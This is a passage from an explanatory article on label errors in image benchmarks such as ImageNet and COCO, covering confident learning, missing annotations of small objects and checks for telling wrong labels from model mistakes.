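| Fine-grained, off the list | The model names a class similar to an unlisted object | 54 | 49 |
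| Spurious correlation | The model names something absent that fits the scene | 52 | 31 |
| Non-prototypical | The object is an unusual example of its class | 30 | 12 |
| Unexplained | None of the above | – | 62 |

The categories describe how the model's answer relates to the label, not what made the picture hard, so none of them concerns the object's size. Calling an ant a cricket is a fine-grained error whether the ant spans 15 pixels or 150. The chinchilla with the syringe is an off-the-list error, although the syringe may also have been an ancillary target. The breakdown of the 378 mistakes therefore can't show how often size or prominence caused them.

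The software also assigns each error to the least serious explanation that fits. It first removes answers that are correct because two classes overlap or the label is incomplete. Incomplete labels explain up to 60% of a model's top-1 errors. The software then looks for fine-grained confusion, and tests for spurious correlations only if no milder explanation fits.

The software is weakest on the errors that an ancillary target is likely to cause. Its classifications matched the panel's for 73% of the mistakes it could explain, but it identified only 7 of the panel's 52 spurious correlations and left 23 of them unexplained. It detects these errors by checking whether the model's answer and a correct label often appear together in other images. For example, it correctly identified the error when a model labelled a picture of a ski mask in the Alps "ski" although no skis were in view. The test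 misses pairs that rarely appear together in the annotated images.

Spurious correlations and off-the-list errors were both more common for man-made objects than for animals and other organisms. Peychev and colleagues suggest that pictures of man-made objects often contain many other things that ImageNet doesn't list. If so, some selection errors would still look like recognition failures even if ImageNet's labels were perfect.

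### Why software flags correct labels on hard pictures

The software of Northcutt and colleagues uses a method called *confident learning*, which needs a classifier that did not train on the images it judges. The method begins with a threshold for each class $j$, which is the average probability that the classifier gives to $j$ on images with that label:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x\in X_j} p_j(x)$$

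where $X_j$ is the set of images with label $j$. If an image has another label but its probability for $j$ reaches $t_j$, the method counts it as a probable member of $j$. (If several classes qualify, it takes the most probable one.) These counts give an estimate of how many labels are wrong. The method then flags that number of images, starting with those that have the lowest margin:

$$m(x) = p_{\text{label}}(x) - \max_{j\neq\text{label}} p_j(x)$$

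In an example with invented figures, the classifier gives the sewing-machine close-up a probability of 5% for "sewing machine" and 70% for "power drill". Because 70% is above the 60% threshold for "power drill", the image counts as a probable power drill, and its margin of −0.65 puts it near the top of the list. A photograph of a power drill labeled "sewing machine" would produce the same numbers. The method uses only the probabilities, so it can't distinguish a wrong label from a correctly labeled picture that the classifier gets wrong.

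The thresholds don't solve this problem because they are averages over a whole class. They adjust for a class that is hard throughout, such as a rare breed of dog, but not for one picture that is much harder than the others in its class, such as one where the object is unusually small or tightly cropped.

Ancillary objects can trigger false alarms even when the classifier has learned perfectly. Yun, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Re-labeling ImageNet*, consider images that show two classes and carry each label half the time. The average training loss for such an image is

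$$-\tfrac12\log p_1 - \tfrac12\log p_2$$

which is lowest when both probabilities are 50%. More generally, the best probabilities match how often each label occurs. If pictures of a dog on a bed have the label "dog" three times out of four, the best classifier gives 75% to the dog and 25% to the bed. A picture with the correct label "bed" then has a margin of −0.5.

On ImageNet, the method flagged 5,440 of the 50,000 validation images. Five crowd workers then looked at each one and said whether they saw the original label, the class that the software proposed, both or neither:

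| What most workers saw | Images | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Only the original label | 2,524 | False alarm |
| Only the proposed class | 1,428 | Wrong label |
| Neither | 293 | Wrong label |
| Both | 597 | Incomplete label |
| No majority | 598 | Possibly undecidable |

So 46% of the flags were false alarms. Northcutt and colleagues count all the other flagged images as label errors, which gives the often-quoted rate of about 6%. But the label is clearly false in only 1,721 of those images, or 3.4% of the validation set. Volkov and colleagues found wrong labels in about 12%, partly because they checked every image, not just those a classifier had flagged.

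Results on other datasets show the same two weaknesses. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports that between 20% and 54% of the labels that confident learning flagged as wrong in two collections of food photographs were correct. Confident learning also flagged 4.6% of supposedly clean labels in CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs. Some of those flags may be justified, since Northcutt and colleagues confirmed errors in almost 6% of that dataset's test labels.

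Confident learning can also miss most of the real errors. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) applied it to 40,000 scanned documents. Human reviewers judged 11.8% of the labels to be wrong or doubtful, while confident learning estimated 2% to 6%, depending on the classifier. With its default settings, it found less than a quarter of the labels the reviewers had identified. A classifier that has learned a common labelling mistake will predict the same wrong label, so the method doesn't flag it.

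*Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) describes a simpler variant that removes from each class the images whose labels get the lowest probability from the classifier. For the class "ladybug", these could include the most distant ladybugs along with any mislabelled beetles. Cleaning a test set this way would raise accuracy by deleting difficult pictures and hide the effect of object size.

Agreement between models doesn't prove that a label is wrong either. Volkov and colleagues looked at 3,541 ImageNet-A images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 gave the same answer, and that answer contradicted the label in 14.8% of cases. On ordinary ImageNet images from the same classes, a shared answer contradicted the new labels in only 2.6% of cases. The researchers take the difference between these rates, which amounts to 433 images, as a lower bound on the number of labelling errors in ImageNet-A.

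That bound assumes the two models are as reliable together on ImageNet-A as on ordinary images. But ImageNet-A consists of pictures that mislead classifiers, so the two models may well make the same mistake more often there. The comparison also accepts several labels for ordinary images but only one for ImageNet-A. If a picture shows a small labeled object beside a more prominent one, both models may name the prominent one, and the label would be incomplete at worst.

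### How small objects cause label errors

Size and label errors can also occur together because people overlook small objects. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), Penquitt, Klees and colleagues re-annotated four datasets that are supposed to give a box and a class for every object. In three rounds, annotators marked objects that earlier annotators had missed. At least eleven people then voted on the class of each object.

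On COCO's 5,000 validation images, the number of objects rose by 40%, from 36,781 to 51,487. Penquitt and colleagues counted 16,219 missing boxes but only 254 objects with the wrong class. When they counted only objects at least 40 pixels tall on which at least 80% of the votes agreed, they found 2,685 missing boxes.

This drop of 83% suggests that most of the missing objects are small, but the stricter count also leaves out objects that people found hard to identify. Some of the difference also comes from annotation conventions, since COCO sometimes uses one box for a whole group. Experts checked separately and found that 13.1% of visible objects had no box in the original annotations, and 6.1% still had none in the new ones, even after a deliberate search.

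In COCO, a missing box makes the label incomplete. ImageNet labels name only one class, so overlooking an object matters most when that object is the target, because the relabelling then records a wrong label. Volkov and colleagues reduce this risk by showing annotators ImageNet's original boxes during a final verification, which was unfinished when they published.

Relabellings also differ in how many small objects they include. ReaL has several labels for 14.9% of the validation images, compared with 33.3% for the relabelling by Volkov and colleagues. One of their images, with the original label "balloon", also shows a tiny minivan and car wheel. A prediction of "minivan" would count as correct only if the relabelling was thorough enough to include it.

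Label errors also arise during training, when a random crop leaves out the labelled object. Yun and colleagues simulated 100 standard crops of each validation image, compared them with the annotated boxes, and found that 8% contained no part of the object. Such a crop keeps the photograph's label during training, so the network learns from a wrong label even when the photograph was labelled correctly.

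Only 23.5% of the crops matched the target's box well, meaning that the overlap was more than half of the total area the two covered. The other crops weren't necessarily useless, because a crop that contains the whole of a small object also fails this test if the object fills less than half of it. The 8% is the better measure of lost targets, and the share must be higher for small objects, which are easier to miss.

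Yun and colleagues corrected the labels by using a stronger classifier to predict which classes were present in each part of every training image. They then labeled each crop with the classes it showed. Training on these labels raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 77.5% to 78.9%. Accuracy was 78.4% with one label per crop and 78.5% with several labels for the whole image. A single machine-made label for the whole image did not improve accuracy.

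The 1.4-point improvement is an average over all of ImageNet, so the gain for small and minor targets may be larger or smaller. The stronger classifier was also trained on single labels and random crops, so it may miss some of the same objects.

### Four checks for a disputed answer

The four situations predict different results when someone checks the label as well as the model:

| Check | Wrong label | Incomplete label | Missed target | Undecidable picture |
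|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every class in the picture | Answer becomes right if it names something visible | Answer becomes right | Answer stays wrong | Depends on which classes the annotators accept |
| Crop to the target, and to a random region of equal size | Neither crop gives the label | Only the target crop gives the label, if the model can recognise the target | Only the target crop gives the label, if the framing was the problem | Answers vary from crop to crop |
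| Ask whether the target is there, and ask the same about similar pictures without it | "No" to all | "Yes" only where it is present, if the model can recognise it | Same as for an incomplete label | No better than guessing |
| Have an expert name everything in view, without seeing the label | Expert doesn't name the labelled class | Expert names the labelled class and the model's answer | Expert names the labelled class but not the model's answer | Experts disagree or can't tell |

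Researchers can test whether a label is true and complete by counting every class that applies to the image as correct and by asking an expert. Cropping the image to the target object and asking the model about it directly test whether the model can recognise that object. A correct answer about another object in the image does not show this.

Kisel and colleagues show a photograph originally labeled "suspension bridge". Qwen3-VL and SigLIP 2 gave this answer, while GPT-4o answered "steel arch bridge", DINOv3 "viaduct", and EVA-02 and two other classifiers "pier". The annotators confirmed the label and added "mountain". Although the original label was incomplete, the five wrong answers match neither label, so they are missed targets.

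The picture also seems classifiable, since two models picked the right class from the full list. Cropping would show whether the framing contributed to the other models' errors. If EVA-02 predicts "suspension bridge" for a crop around the bridge but not for a crop of a random region, the original framing contributed to its error. If it still predicts "pier" for the bridge crop, it may confuse the two classes or have learned from mislabelled bridges like the one Volkov and colleagues found.

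"Pier" can also mean a pillar that supports a bridge. If the class includes such pillars and one is in view, "pier" correctly names part of the bridge, and the label is incomplete after all. An expert can't settle this from the photograph alone, because it depends on the definition of the class.

In an invented example, a photograph labelled "corkscrew" shows a Labrador retriever on a picnic blanket, with a small corkscrew beside a wine bottle. The model predicts "Labrador retriever".

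An expert lists a dog, a bottle and a corkscrew in the photograph, so the label "corkscrew" is incomplete. The model's answer, "dog", is correct if every class present is accepted. The model can also recognise the corkscrew. It gives "corkscrew" for eighteen of twenty slightly different crops around the object and for none of twenty random regions, although it gives "wine bottle" for some of those regions. It also classifies the whole photograph as containing a corkscrew, and similar picnic scenes without one as not containing one.

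If the dog were a chinchilla and the model answered "hamster", the crops and the direct questions would give the same results as before, but accepting every class would no longer help. The answer would count as a missed target, even though the model had again named the animal instead of the corkscrew.

### Where the checks fail

Accepting the label of any object in an image can hide a model's weakness, because the model is marked correct even if it recognizes only the easiest object. Volkov and colleagues measured this with 38,628 crops, each extending as far as possible around one annotated object without touching another. The crops cover 82% of the image on average. EVA-02 scored 91.4% on whole images with all labels accepted but 77.8% on these crops, and Gemma 4 fell from 75.4% to 65.8%. The crops include only some of the objects and remove some context, so the difference only roughly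 measures how much the easier objects had helped.

Cropping can remove clues that the model needs, and a random region that contains such a clue can lead the model to predict the label even if the target isn't in it. If the label is wrong, there may be no object to draw a box around, so the experimenter has to try many regions, which raises the chance that the model predicts the label by luck.

Direct questions are unreliable for models that infer objects from the scene, as GPT-4o-mini did in the tests by Hosseini and colleagues. Multiple-choice questions don't necessarily help. Kisel and colleagues gave GPT-4o four options, including the original label and the annotators' replacement. On 36 images with a single replacement label, it chose the replacement about 52% of the time. An ordinary classifier can't answer questions, but an experimenter can check whether it scores the label higher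 on the picture than on similar pictures without the target.

Penquitt and colleagues found that annotators were more likely to choose a class if it was proposed to them, by 16.8 percentage points for kitchen objects in COCO and 4.5 points for animals. The expert in the table should therefore name the objects without seeing the label or the model's answer. But an expert who doesn't know what to look for may overlook a small target, so it is useful to look again with the candidate names after completing the first list.

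Some classes also need specialist knowledge to label. An expert on the weasel family relabelled 159 ImageNet pictures from four classes and kept the original label for only 112. Kisel and colleagues report that with the expert's labels, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 64.2% to 84.3%, and EVA-02's from 73.6% to 80.5%. Even specialists have trouble with polecats and domestic ferrets, which are closely related and can interbreed. Telling them apart often depends on the animal's surroundings, which a close-up may leave out.

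Sometimes a photograph doesn't contain enough information to determine the correct label. Volkov and colleagues identified one snake as a sidewinder, not a Saharan horned viper, by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah. A classifier that confuses the two species may have used all the information in the image.

An expert may have a more detailed image than the model was given. If a bird is 80 pixels wide in the original file and 8 pixels wide after resizing, the expert can name it from the original even though it may be impossible to identify in the model's copy. The expert should therefore look at the model's copy first and then at the original. If the expert can identify the class only from the original, the label is fine and the detail was lost before the image reached the model.
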